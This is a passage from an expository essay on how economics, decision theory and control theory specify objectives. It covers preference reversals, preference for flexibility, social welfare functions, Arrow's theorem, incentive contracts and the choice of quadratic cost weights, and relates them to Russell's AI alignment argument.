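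| Experiment | Students | Price | Stakes | Chose safer bet: share pricing long shot higher | Chose long shot: share pricing safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Selling | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Buying | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Selling | Real money | 56% | 11% |

In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. Students who reversed themselves rated their preferences as strongly as those who did not, so they were not indifferent. Random mistakes do not explain the pattern either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which each student had one true preference and sometimes made mistakes, but the best-fitting version wrongly implied that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common.

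The second experiment is the weakest evidence against utility theory. Paying for a bet changes the possible final outcomes, so some reversals between choices and buying prices are consistent with the theory. The third experiment is stronger evidence, though it had only 14 students. The researchers played the bets on a roulette wheel and paid out between 80 cents and $8. They asked every question three times and reminded the students of their earlier answers. To encourage honest prices, they used the wheel to generate a random offer for each bet. A student sold the bet if the offer was at least the price he had named, and otherwise played it, so naming a false price could only lose him a sale he wanted or force one he didn't. Six of the 14 still reversed themselves whenever they had chosen the safer bet, and five more did so sometimes.

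Afterwards the researchers tried to talk eleven of these students out of it. In one interview, which Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, the student preferred the safer bet but valued it at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein sold him the long shot for 550 points, exchanged it for the safer bet, which he liked better, and bought that back for 401. She then had both bets and 149 of his points, and could have repeated this indefinitely. He saw the problem, but said he would be lowering his price for the long shot only to look rational and would not be happier playing it. Of the eleven students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so after seeing this money pump, and two refused to change anything.

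Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. A person who names a price starts from the amount she could win and adjusts it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more students priced the long shot above the safer bet, with a correlation of 0.55, but the relative size of the prizes was almost uncorrelated with their choices. Possible losses affected choices strongly and prices hardly at all.

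Lichtenstein and Slovic did not insist that this was irrational, since shortcuts save effort and may do little harm when nobody is trying to exploit them. But they warned that utilities inferred from prices or choices are suspect, because the answer is likely to depend on how the researcher asks.

Economists had reason to hope that the result was an artifact of psychologists' methods. David Grether and Charles Plott tested this in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but the reversals survived their changes to the design, as Collins and James (2015) report. Paying people according to their answers even appeared to make reversals more common, although that conclusion depends on how one measures them. In 1996 James Cox and Grether reduced the number of reversals. Other experimenters found that prices from repeated auctions reduced the amounts of money at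 stake in the reversals.

These later results are more useful for predicting prices in a busy market than for determining what people wanted in the first place. A trader who becomes consistent after many rounds may have discovered her preferences, or she may have formed them in response to the auction, as Bowles's work would suggest. Neither possibility justifies treating her first-round price as a measure of a fixed objective.

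### Economists who modeled uncertain tastes

Some economists dropped the assumption that people know their own objectives long before Russell complained about it. The Yale economist Tjalling Koopmans circulated *On Flexibility of Future Preference* in 1962 and published it in 1964. People who are unsure what they will want have a reason to keep their options open. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans wrote that he aimed to express formally "a present preference for flexibility in future preferences."

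Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned this into a theory of choosing among menus, from which a person will later pick one item. Suppose a diner is booking a restaurant for Friday. She is equally likely to want fish or steak that night, and the dish she wants is worth 10 to her and the other 0. A restaurant that serves only fish is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and so is one that serves only steak. A restaurant that serves both is worth 10, because she will order whichever she wants. If she already knew her taste, the two-dish menu would be worth no more than the better single-dish menu. An observer who sees her strictly prefer the two-dish menu to both single-dish menus can therefore attribute to her some uncertainty about what she will want.

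In general, Kreps's value for a menu *M* can be written as

V(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) max over *x* in *M* of *u*(*x*, *s*),

where *s* is a possible future taste, *p*(*s*) its probability and *u*(*x*, *s*) the utility of dish *x* to someone with that taste. He showed that preferences among menus fit this form if they meet two main conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any part of it, and if adding a dish to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first must bring none either. A dieter who would rather not see the cake violates the first condition. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxed both conditions and still obtained a formula that adds up values across possible tastes.

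The extra 5 that the diner gets from the second dish depends on when she finds out what she wants. If she had to order when she booked, the two-dish menu would be worth only 5. If by Friday she could guess her own taste correctly four times out of five, the menu would be worth 8.

Her choice of menu reveals less about her than the formula suggests. Suppose she has only a 25 percent chance of wanting fish, but fish is worth 20 and steak 6.67 when she wants them. Each single-dish menu is still worth 5 and the two-dish menu 10, so she would book the same restaurants. Sadowski (2009) points out in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility* that earlier menu models could not separate people's tastes from their beliefs about their tastes. He separated them by letting the choice of menu depend on information from outside.

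In 2001 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini instead used menus of lotteries, such as a 30 percent chance of fish and a 70 percent chance of steak, to identify which future tastes a person considers possible. Ahn and Sarver (2021) combine the choice of menu with what people later choose from it. If the diner orders fish on a quarter of her visits and anticipated this correctly, she assigned a 25 percent probability to wanting fish, and her utilities can then be worked out from her choices of menu. Their theory also covers people who overlook a taste altogether. A diner who books the fish restaurant without considering that she might want steak, and then finds that she does, was mistaken about her own objective, and a theory that assumes she knows her preferences cannot describe that mistake.

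Kreps's diner learns her taste by waiting, but Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot studied people who have to try things to find out whether they like them. In their theory of adaptive utility, a person starts with probabilities for her possible utility functions, compares the satisfaction she expected with what she got, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot 1987) describes early experiments with unfamiliar things as an investment that yields information.

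For example, a regular at a café has a usual dish worth 6 to her and has never tried the special, which is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. On her last evening in town she should order the usual, because the special is worth only 5 on average. With two evenings left she should try the special. It is worth 5 on average on the first evening. On the second, she can order it again if it was good or go back to the usual if it was not, which is worth 8 on average. The total is 13, compared with 12 for ordering the usual twice.

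*Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (Houlding, 2008) found that adaptive utility had received little attention since Cyert and DeGroot introduced it in the 1970s, and that nobody had explored its foundations. So although economists could model unknown preferences, Russell's picture of a field that takes preferences as known is closer to what most of them did.

Witsenhausen, a control theorist at Bell Laboratories, published nearly the same complaint as Russell's in an economics journal. In *On the Uncertainty of Future Preferences* (1974), he wrote that optimization theorists had largely ignored the possibility that planners would change their minds. Americans gave the environment more weight when judging energy policy in 1973 than they had in 1953, and he thought a planner in 1953 should have foreseen that some such change was possible. Planners typically optimize as if current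 opinion were permanent and optimize again when it changes, but by then they may have built something that is costly to undo. Witsenhausen suggested that officials who reject an "optimal" plan for a more flexible one may be allowing for changes in preferences without saying so.

His remedy was to choose the policy that the final year's planners would be expected to rate highest. This treats later opinion as wiser than earlier opinion, an assumption he called optimistic. Adding up every year's ratings would avoid favoring the final year, but the total would depend on arbitrary units, as the newspaper seller's average did.

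### The diner and the robot

A machine that is uncertain about someone else's preferences faces much the same calculation as Kreps's diner. In Russell's off-switch game, a robot that waits keeps open the options of acting and switching off until a person who knows which is better can choose. The diner who books the two-dish restaurant likewise keeps both dishes available so that she can choose later, when she knows which she prefers.

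But the diner learns what she wants by getting hungry, while the robot has to infer it from someone else's behavior, as in inverse reinforcement learning. This exposes it to the problem Lichtenstein and Slovic found. If the robot watched the students choose between bets, it would often conclude that they preferred the safer one, but if it asked them for prices, it would conclude that they preferred the long shot. More evidence of the same kind would only strengthen whichever conclusion it had reached. The robot may also change the tastes it is trying to learn, as Russell accuses social media algorithms of doing.

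A mistaken model also does more harm in a robot than in economics. If Kreps is wrong about the diner, he will only predict the wrong booking. But if designers leave steak off the robot's list of things a person might want, the robot won't pay extra for a restaurant that also serves steak, and a person who wants steak on Friday may be unable to order it.

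## Economics: social welfare, central bank losses and incentive pay

Economists attribute a utility function to a shopper, but they need an assigned objective to advise a government on taxes, a central bank on interest rates or an employer on pay. These are the parts of economics that Russell's description is most likely to fit.

### A welfare function left blank

In 1938 the economist Abram Bergson proposed a function that assigns a number to every possible state of the economy, where a state specifies who consumes what and how much each person works. Only the ranking of the states matters, as with ordinal utility. Paul Samuelson refined the idea in a 1947 book, and economists came to call it the Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function.

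The Cambridge economists Alfred Marshall and A. C. Pigou had measured a community's welfare by adding up people's satisfactions. Bergson objected that facts alone could not settle what welfare is. He and Samuelson took the ethical content of the social welfare function from outside economics, without requiring any particular ethical view. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, quote Samuelson's remark that "any possible opinion is admissible." Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa (2021), in *Individualism and Ethics*, report that Samuelson followed his teacher Frank Knight in insisting that welfare judgments rest on ethical assumptions.

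Bergson and Samuelson could leave the function unspecified because some conclusions hold under many ethical views. Suppose Ann has ten loaves of bread, Ben has ten bottles of wine, and both would like to swap some. Any function that rises when someone becomes better off by her own standards and nobody becomes worse off will rise if they trade. But to judge whether Ann should have had some of the wine to begin with, someone has to give the function a definite shape. Fleurbaey and Mongin defend the function against its critics, yet they concede that it was useless for policy decisions because Bergson and Samuelson never specified its shape. The objective is thus almost purely exogenous, but it is not fixed and known.

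### Arrow's theorem

In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), Arrow asked whether any satisfactory rule could turn citizens' individual rankings into a ranking for society. The paper came from a study that he published as a book the next year.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options from best to worst. The first ranks them disarmament, cold war, hot war; the second ranks them cold war, hot war, disarmament; and the third ranks them hot war, disarmament, cold war. One majority then prefers disarmament to cold war, another prefers cold war to hot war, and a third prefers hot war to disarmament, so society has no best option.

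Arrow wanted a social ranking that is complete and transitive, and he put five conditions on the rule that produces it:

1. It works for every combination of rankings that citizens might hold.
2. If an option rises in some people's rankings and falls in nobody's, and nothing else changes, society still prefers it to everything it preferred it to before.
3. Society's choice among some options depends only on how people rank those options (the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*).
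4. The rule does not fix society's ranking of any two options in advance, whatever people want. Arrow called a rule that does this *imposed*.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always adopts.

He proved that no rule meets all five conditions when people may rank at least three options in any order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives a modern version that replaces the second and fourth with a single requirement, that society prefer whatever everyone prefers.

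The proof is short for two people. Suppose Ann and Ben's town can build a library, a park or a pool, and Ann gets her way whenever she prefers the library to the park and Ben disagrees. Suppose also that Ann ranks them in the order library, park, pool, and Ben ranks them in the order park, pool, library. Society then prefers the library to the park, because Ann gets her way, and the park to the pool, because both of them prefer it. By transitivity, society prefers the library to the pool, although Ben does not. Under the third condition, this choice depends only on how Ann and Ben rank the library and the pool, so Ann gets her way whenever she prefers the library to the pool and Ben disagrees. Repeating the argument for the other pairs shows that she is a dictator.

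If neither of them can be a dictator, society must therefore be indifferent whenever they disagree. Suppose Ann ranks the library first, the park second and the pool third, while Ben ranks the pool first, the library second and the park third. Both prefer the library to the park, so society does too. They disagree about the park and the pool, so society is indifferent between those, and must therefore prefer the library to the pool. But Ann and Ben also disagree about the library and the pool, so society should be indifferent between them, which is a contradiction.

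Arrow called his conditions value judgments and accepted that people could question them. Critics have objected most to the third. He defended it with an example of an election in which three club members rank four candidates and give them 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. Two members rank them *x*, *y*, *z*, *w* and the third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*, so *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* drops out, *x* and *z* tie, which looks arbitrary because all three members had put *y* below *x*.

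The condition is less obvious when society is dividing goods. Arrow imagined a fair distribution in which wine lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then supposed that all the wine is destroyed. He thought the wine lovers should not then get more than an equal share of the bread, because tastes for things nobody can have should not count, but he presented this as his own view. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, considers the condition an unfortunate idea that Arrow took from logical positivism, the philosophy that dismissed untestable claims as meaningless.

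Together, the first and third conditions stop the rule from comparing one person's gain with another's loss. Arrow's result therefore shows that individual rankings alone cannot determine the objective. Whoever sets it must add either a comparison between people or an assumption that their values are alike enough to avoid conflict.

Arrow thought this refuted Bergson, since Bergson's function must also give a social ranking for each set of tastes. Samuelson replied that Bergson needed a ranking only for the tastes people actually have. Fleurbaey and Mongin find this reply confused, but they agree that Bergson was not refuted, because he never required the rankings for different sets of tastes to be consistent with one another in the way the third condition does.

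They also describe a function that uses only individual rankings and has no dictator. Suppose that after trading, Ann has eight loaves and two bottles, which she considers as good as four of each. Ben has two loaves and eight bottles, which he considers as good as five of each. There are ten loaves and ten bottles altogether, so Ann's share is equivalent to 40 percent of everything and Ben's to 50 percent. The function sets social welfare at the lower figure, 40 percent. This breaks Arrow's third condition because the result depends on how Ann and Ben rank bundles that nobody is proposing to give them. The function also assumes that the person with the lowest share matters most, an ethical judgment that neither Ann nor Ben supplied.

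In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, Samuelson writes that every ethical code is imposed in Arrow's sense, and he is content with that. A just man, for example, gives his second coat to a beggar because his creed requires it, whether or not he feels like it that day.

### Harsanyi's weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi got further than Arrow by starting with preferences among lotteries. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that if everyone prefers one lottery to another, or everyone is indifferent between them, society is too. He proved that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

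A small example shows where the sum comes from. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 with a house and 0 without one. Society's utility is 0 if neither has a house, *a* if only Ann has one and *b* if only Ben has one. If the town flips a coin to decide which of them gets a house, society's expected utility is (*a* + *b*)/2. If it instead flips a coin to decide whether both get houses or neither does, society's expected utility is half its utility when both have houses. Ann and Ben each have a 50 percent chance of getting a house either way, so both are indifferent between the two coin flips, and society must be as well. Society's utility when both have houses must therefore be *a* + *b*.

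Harsanyi's assumptions rule out preferring the second coin flip to the first. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the second, because it never leaves one neighbor with a house and the other without one.

The theorem also leaves *a* and *b* open. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* explains that some people's utilities can therefore count for more than others'. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining an observer with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. But the units of Ann's and Ben's utilities are arbitrary, so equal weights mean nothing until someone puts the utilities on a common scale. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit him with the first compelling arguments for adding up well-being, which earlier utilitarians had taken for granted, though whether the utilities in his sum measure well-being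 is open to dispute. Harsanyi derived the form of the objective, but the relative weights on people's utilities stayed exogenous. Russell lists the same problem, how a machine should act when its actions affect several people, among the open questions for his own proposal.

### The central bank's weights

A central bank can't leave its objective blank, because it has to set an interest rate. Economists usually give it the loss function

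L = (π − π*)² + λ*x*²,

where π is inflation, π* the inflation target and *x* the output gap, the percentage by which the economy produces more or less than it can sustain. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two goals.

This form comes from the work of two Dutch economists, Jan Tinbergen and Henri Theil. Tinbergen had policy makers name a target for each goal and then solved for the policies that would reach all of them, which requires enough policy instruments. In a Michigan State doctoral thesis, *Choice of Performance Index for the Optimal Control of Macroeconomic Systems*, Park (1973) confirms for a class of linear models that the number of goals a government can bring to chosen long-run values equals the number of instruments it controls. Theil dealt with the shortage of instruments by letting policy makers miss their targets and minimize a weighted sum of the squared misses.

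The weight λ can change policy a great deal. Suppose an oil shock would push inflation 2 points above target, and each 1 percent of output the bank gives up lowers inflation by half a point. With λ at 1, the bank should let output fall 0.8 percent below its sustainable level and accept inflation 1.6 points above target. With λ at 0.25, it should let output fall 2 percent and get inflation down to 1 point above target. Squaring the deviations also builds in the judgment that inflation below target is as harmful as inflation the same distance above it.

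Economists have often picked λ by judgment. In the late 1990s Julio Rotemberg and Michael Woodford derived it from the utility of households in a model economy. Firms in the model change their prices at different times, so inflation makes the prices of similar goods diverge and people buy the wrong mix of them. The resulting loss of utility is approximately quadratic in inflation and the output gap, and λ depends on features of the economy such as how often firms change prices. When firms change prices rarely, inflation does more damage and λ is smaller.

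A weight derived in this way is no longer exogenous, at least to the economist's analysis. But anyone who is wrong about how firms set prices will now also be wrong about what the bank should aim for, so uncertainty about the model becomes uncertainty about the objective. The household's utility is also an attributed objective, with all the difficulties of the objective attributed to the shopper. A model with one typical household also leaves out the fact that some people lose their jobs in a recession while others lose almost nothing.

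Economists could instead try to infer the weights from what policy makers do, a method known as inverse optimal control. Park tried it on rules invented for the purpose. In a small model of prices and interest rates, Park designed a money-supply rule to stabilize prices, then looked for weights that would make this rule the best one. The weights were 24,649 on squared price changes and 1 on squared interest-rate changes. For a rule designed to stabilize the interest rate, they were 1 on squared price changes and 594,441 on squared interest-rate changes.

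These results look sensible, but a larger model that included unemployment gave an odder one. Park again designed a rule to stabilize prices, yet the recovered weight on unemployment was about eight times the weight on prices. The weight on prices was still far higher than under a rule designed for full employment, so comparing the two rules would have given some evidence of their different aims. Anyone who had only the price rule, and read its weights as priorities, would have concluded that Park cared most about unemployment.

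Park also proved that the weights are generally not unique and found this reassuring, because the exact choice of objective matters less if many objectives lead to the same policy. That is a fair point about choosing a policy, but it makes it harder to discover what a policy maker wants. The same problem arose when two utility functions fit the fruit shopper's purchases.

The rule that stabilized prices in Park's first model required the money supply to keep shrinking, which Park thought politically infeasible if the changes were large. The objective included no cost for this, and Park recommended further work with such costs included. Park therefore did not regard the first objective as a faithful statement of what the policy should achieve.

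### Paying for what can be measured

An employer may know exactly what she wants but be unable to write it into a contract. Standardized tests measure pupils' basic skills but are poor measures of curiosity or creative thinking. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may neglect everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used this example to explain why many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of performance.

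In their model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, at a personal cost C(*t*₁, *t*₂). The employer gains B(*t*₁, *t*₂) but observes only *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is a random error with variance σ². She pays a fixed wage plus α for each unit of *x*. The fixed wage only moves money between the two of them, so the best α is the one that maximizes their joint surplus,

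B(*t*₁, *t*₂) − C(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½*r*α²σ²,

given that the worker will choose the efforts that suit him best. The last term is the cost of making his pay depend on luck, and *r* measures how much he dislikes risk. If he puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the marginal values of effort on the first and second tasks, and C₁₁, C₁₂ and C₂₂ are second derivatives of the worker's cost. For each unit of effort the worker adds to the first task, he takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from the second.

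Suppose an extra hour of teaching basic skills is worth $10 to the school and takes half an hour away from teaching creative thinking. If an hour of creative thinking is also worth $10, the extra hour brings a net gain of $5. The best bonus is $5 an hour if the tests are perfectly accurate, and less if they are noisy and the teacher dislikes risk. If creative thinking is worth $20 an hour, the school loses as much as it gains, and the best bonus is zero however accurate the tests are. At $30 an hour the formula gives a bonus of −$5, a penalty for good scores. But a teacher can lower pupils' scores without any effort, so the school should again pay no bonus.

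The result is starker when the worker doesn't care how he divides his time. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who will willingly work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he is careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. If she pays any bonus for speed, he spends all his time on speed, but under a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer either task and divides his time as she asks. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk. It depends, though, on his being exactly indifferent between the tasks and willing to do as she asks, and she would have to monitor a builder who slightly preferred fast work.

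The evidence they cite fits the theory fairly well. The best predictor of whether an electronics firm employed its own salespeople or used independent agents on commission was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Fast-food companies typically gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit incentives, while franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and kept the rest. A franchisee owns the restaurant's future value and so has a reason to look after it, whereas a manager on a large commission might let it run down.

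The employer in this model has a scalar, fixed and known objective, much as Russell describes. But she knows that the test score is a surrogate, and she works out how strongly to reward it, if at all. This is very different from telling a machine to maximize a formula.

### Incomplete contracts and machines

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) connects this work to AI. A complete contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, and economists have long accepted that people can seldom write one. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200, for example, doesn't mention hurricanes or rotten peas. People fail to foresee some events, find others too costly to describe, and leave out things that no court could verify. They also deliberately leave some terms open because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell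 and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these reasons in the design of rewards for machines, and conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

Drawing on Holmstrom and Milgrom, they argue that a car's designers may need to reward speed less than they otherwise would, because speed is easy to reward but courtesy to other drivers is hard to reward.

Russell notes that his assistance games resemble the employer's problem, but with one large difference, which is that a robot, unlike a human employee, has no interests of its own. In the corresponding special case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker has the same objective as the employer, so he does what is best for both of them without a bonus. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply that a machine acts on the reward its designers wrote, so whenever that reward differs from what the designers wanted, they and the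 machine are in conflict much as an employer and a worker are.

A fixed wage works for the teacher because he likes teaching and will encourage curiosity without a bonus. A machine has no such interest, so removing its reward for test scores does not by itself lead it to encourage curiosity. Weakening one reward helps only if something else, such as a rough reward for encouraging curiosity, guides the machine toward the intended behavior.

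Employees also understand things that a contract leaves unsaid. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a person hired to carry boxes across a room, each rewarded only per box. When someone puts a vase in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the person walks around it because she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Adding a penalty for broken vases would deal with this case, but not with one in which the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need and nobody cares about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want machines that can consult a community's norms as the need arises, much as people do.

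## Control theory: choosing the quadratic cost

A control engineer who picks the wrong cost function can find out the same afternoon by simulating the machine, and then pick another, whereas an employer who rewards the wrong thing may not find out until her staff have changed how they work. The best-known method that lets engineers revise the cost this way is the *linear-quadratic regulator*, which dates from 1960. As formally defined, it closely matches Russell's description of control theory, because it minimizes a fixed cost that measures deviation from desired behavior.

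### The linear-quadratic regulator

Suppose a motor moves a camera along a rail, and a controller has to bring the camera back to a mark whenever someone bumps it. Let *x* be the camera's distance from the mark in meters and *u* the speed that the controller orders in meters per second. The engineer wants the camera back quickly but doesn't want to run the motor hard, so she minimizes

V = ∫ (*qx*² + *ru*²) d*t*,

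where the integral adds up the cost at every moment from now on. The weight *q* is the price of being away from the mark, and *r* is the price of moving fast. Doubling both weights doubles every cost and leaves the best controller the same, so only the ratio *q*/*r* matters.

Suppose the controller orders a speed of −*Kx*, so that the camera heads for the mark at a speed proportional to its distance. Engineers call *K* the gain. A camera that starts at distance *x*₀ is at distance *x*₀ exp(−*Kt*) after *t* seconds, and its total cost is

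V = ½*x*₀²(*q*/*K* + *rK*).

A higher gain brings the camera back sooner, which lowers the first term, but it also works the motor harder, which raises the second. The sum is smallest when *K* is the square root of *q*/*r*. No other rule gives a smaller sum, even one that is not proportional to the distance.

Most machines have several state variables, such as position, speed and angle, and often several inputs. The method then requires linear dynamics, d*x*/d*t* = A*x* + B*u*, where *x* and *u* are now lists of numbers and A and B are matrices that describe the machine. The cost becomes the integral of *x*′Q*x* + *u*′R*u*, with a matrix Q of weights on deviations and a matrix R of weights on effort (the prime marks a transpose). The best rule is again proportional, *u* = −K*x*, with K = R⁻¹B′M, where M solves the *Riccati equation*

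0 = MA + A′M − MBR⁻¹B′M + Q.

For the camera, A is 0 and B is 1, so the equation reduces to M²/*r* = *q*. The gain M/*r* is therefore the square root of *q*/*r*, as before.

Rudolf Kalman published this solution in 1960. Engineers already had solutions to some versions of the problem, but *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) explains that these did not lead easily to efficient algorithms, especially for machines with several inputs. Kalman's matrices suited digital computers, and engineers on the Apollo moon program soon used them through software called the Automatic Synthesis Program.

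The software needs the weights Q and R before it can start. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control*, a chapter of Bernard Friedland's textbook *Control System Design*, treats finding the gain from given weights as a problem in numerical analysis. The control engineer's problem is to choose the weights.

### Working backward from the response

With gain *K*, the camera covers about 63 percent of the distance to the mark in 1/*K* seconds, called its time constant. To get a time constant of half a second, an engineer needs a gain of 2 and so sets *q*/*r* to 4. The table shows the results for three ratios when the camera starts one meter from the mark.

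| *q*/*r* | Gain | Time constant (s) | Initial speed (m/s) | Total squared distance | Total squared speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.125 | 2 |

She arrived at 4 by starting from the half second, not by asking how much a meter of error matters compared with a meter per second of speed. Any other method that produced a gain of 2 would have served her equally well. The cost is an input to the Riccati equation, but she derived it from the behavior she wanted.

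The weight on effort often has a similar origin. If the motor can't exceed 1.5 meters per second, it can't deliver the initial speeds in the last two rows. Friedland explains that a controller whose commands exceed what its motor can supply may behave very differently from the linear prediction, and may become unstable. Engineers therefore make R large enough to keep commands within the motor's range in normal operation. In that case *r* reflects the motor's limits, and a stronger motor would let the engineer reduce it. It doesn't represent the price of electricity or of anything else she cares about.

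Sometimes the weights do come close to what people want. In one of Friedland's examples, a single heater serves two zones of a house, perhaps downstairs and upstairs, and can't hold both at the desired temperature. The designer might give more weight to downstairs by day and to upstairs at night, because that is where people are likely to be, though squaring the temperature error is still the designer's choice.

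Many engineers get their first set of weights from *Bryson's rule*, named after the American engineer Arthur Bryson. They divide each squared variable by the square of the largest value they will accept. If the camera should stay within 0.5 meters of the mark and the motor should stay below 1 meter per second, then *q* is 1/0.5² = 4 and *r* is 1/1² = 1. The gain is again 2, and at half a meter from the mark the controller sets the motor speed to exactly 1 meter per second. With more variables, the results rarely match the limits this closely, so engineers adjust the weights afterward.

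Bryson's rule also removes the units, so an engineer can add degrees of pitch to meters of altitude. This sets a trade-off between variables. A camera at its distance limit receives the same penalty as a motor at its speed limit, though an engineer can use the rule without believing that the two are equally bad.

### Cut and try

Working backward is harder for larger systems. Friedland considers it impractical to predict how a given pair of weighting matrices will affect the machine's behavior. He recommends computing the gains for a range of weights, simulating each design and keeping the one whose response is closest to what the designer wants. With the software of the time, an engineer could try a dozen or more combinations in a few hours.

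For example, a designer might start by penalizing only the position error and the effort. The machine may then move faster than she wants, so she adds a penalty on velocity and runs the program again. Friedland admits that the quadratic integral is "rarely the true design objective," and his procedure makes sense only if the designer has some other standard for judging the results.

Engineers had described the same practice in the early 1960s. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965), a report for NASA, quotes a 1963 paper in which P. A. Reynolds and E. G. Rynaski of the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory explained how they chose weights. They used the cost partly to express what they wanted to minimize on physical grounds, and partly as a setting to vary until the design looked right. They concluded that "the real criterion of performance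 is judgment applied during the 'cut-and-try' procedure." In *Design of Linear Flight Control Systems Using Optimal Control Theory*, Rynaski, Reynolds and Shed (1964) applied optimal control to an aircraft like the X-15 rocket plane and to a large flexible booster.

Three years after Kalman published his solution, Reynolds and Rynaski said they did not think their cost was faithful to what they wanted, which is unusually direct evidence of how a field's users saw their objective. The cost was scalar, and it stayed fixed while the program computed and while the aircraft flew. But they revised it between designs, using a standard they never wrote down as a formula.

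Theorists of the period fit Russell's complaint better. In *Modern Control System Theory and Human Control Functions*, a second report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler observe that much of modern control theory assumes the engineer can state every trade-off completely and in numbers. In flight control, this could mean combining trajectory errors, fuel, control effort, elapsed time and the error at the destination into one number. They expected engineers to find this hard, but thought it might be reasonable for a theorist to ask it of them. Russell's remark that objectives are "simply implanted" describes this division of labor fairly well, at least from the theorist's side.

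Born and Kai's *Optimal Control Theory (OWEM) Applied to a Helicopter* (1975) still named the choice of weighting matrices as a major obstacle to using the theory. *Optimal Linear Control* (1979), a Honeywell report to the Office of Naval Research by Harvey, Safonov and colleagues, found that with few exceptions the benefits promised around 1960 had not arrived. Practicing engineers kept their older methods, which dealt directly with specifications such as response time and peak overshoot. It was not clear which Q and R would meet such specifications. This seems to conflict with Bernhard and Deschamps's account of quick adoption, but Apollo may have been one of the exceptions.

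Harvey and colleagues set out to make the backward reasoning systematic. They showed that, for a machine with one input and *n* state variables, *n* numbers are enough to describe all the optimal designs. One is the weight on effort, which controls how quickly the machine responds. The other *n* − 1 describe the patterns of motion that the machine approaches as that weight approaches zero. The engineer chooses the patterns and the speed, which determine the weights. Harvey and colleagues also extended the method to several inputs and applied it to a flight control system and a jet engine. The engineer who turned half a second into *q*/*r* = 4 did the same thing with *n* = 1.

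### Which control laws are optimal

Engineers who choose the cost to get the behavior they want may wonder whether every behavior has a cost that produces it. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, took up this question as the *inverse problem* of optimal control, which is to find all the costs for which a given control law is optimal. For the camera, a gain of *K* is optimal whenever *q*/*r* equals *K*². Obermayer and Muckler work out a slightly more general case, in which the device also drifts back toward its target by itself at a rate *a*. With *r* set to 1, the weight on the error that makes *K* optimal is *K*(*K* + 2*a*).

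Kalman considered linear systems with one input, a quadratic cost with constant weights, and a controller that can measure every state variable. His condition uses the *return difference*. If an engineer cuts the feedback loop and sends a steady oscillation of size 1 into the cut, the return difference is the difference between the signal that goes in and the signal that comes back around the loop. Kalman proved that a stable control law is optimal for some cost of this kind if and only if the return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. Engineers had long used feedback to make systems less sensitive to variations in their components, and feedback does this at frequencies where that absolute value is greater than 1, so the condition describes optimality in terms that an engineer from before 1960 would have recognized.

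Suppose the controller of a heavier camera sets its acceleration, *u*, to −*k*₁*x* − *k*₂*v*, where *v* is the camera's velocity. Kalman's condition then rules out any gains for which *k*₂² < 2*k*₁. The gains *k*₁ = 4 and *k*₂ = 3 satisfy the condition, and the corresponding cost at each moment is 16*x*² + *v*² + *u*². With these gains, a camera released one meter from the mark first reaches it after 1.8 seconds and overshoots by about 3 centimeters.

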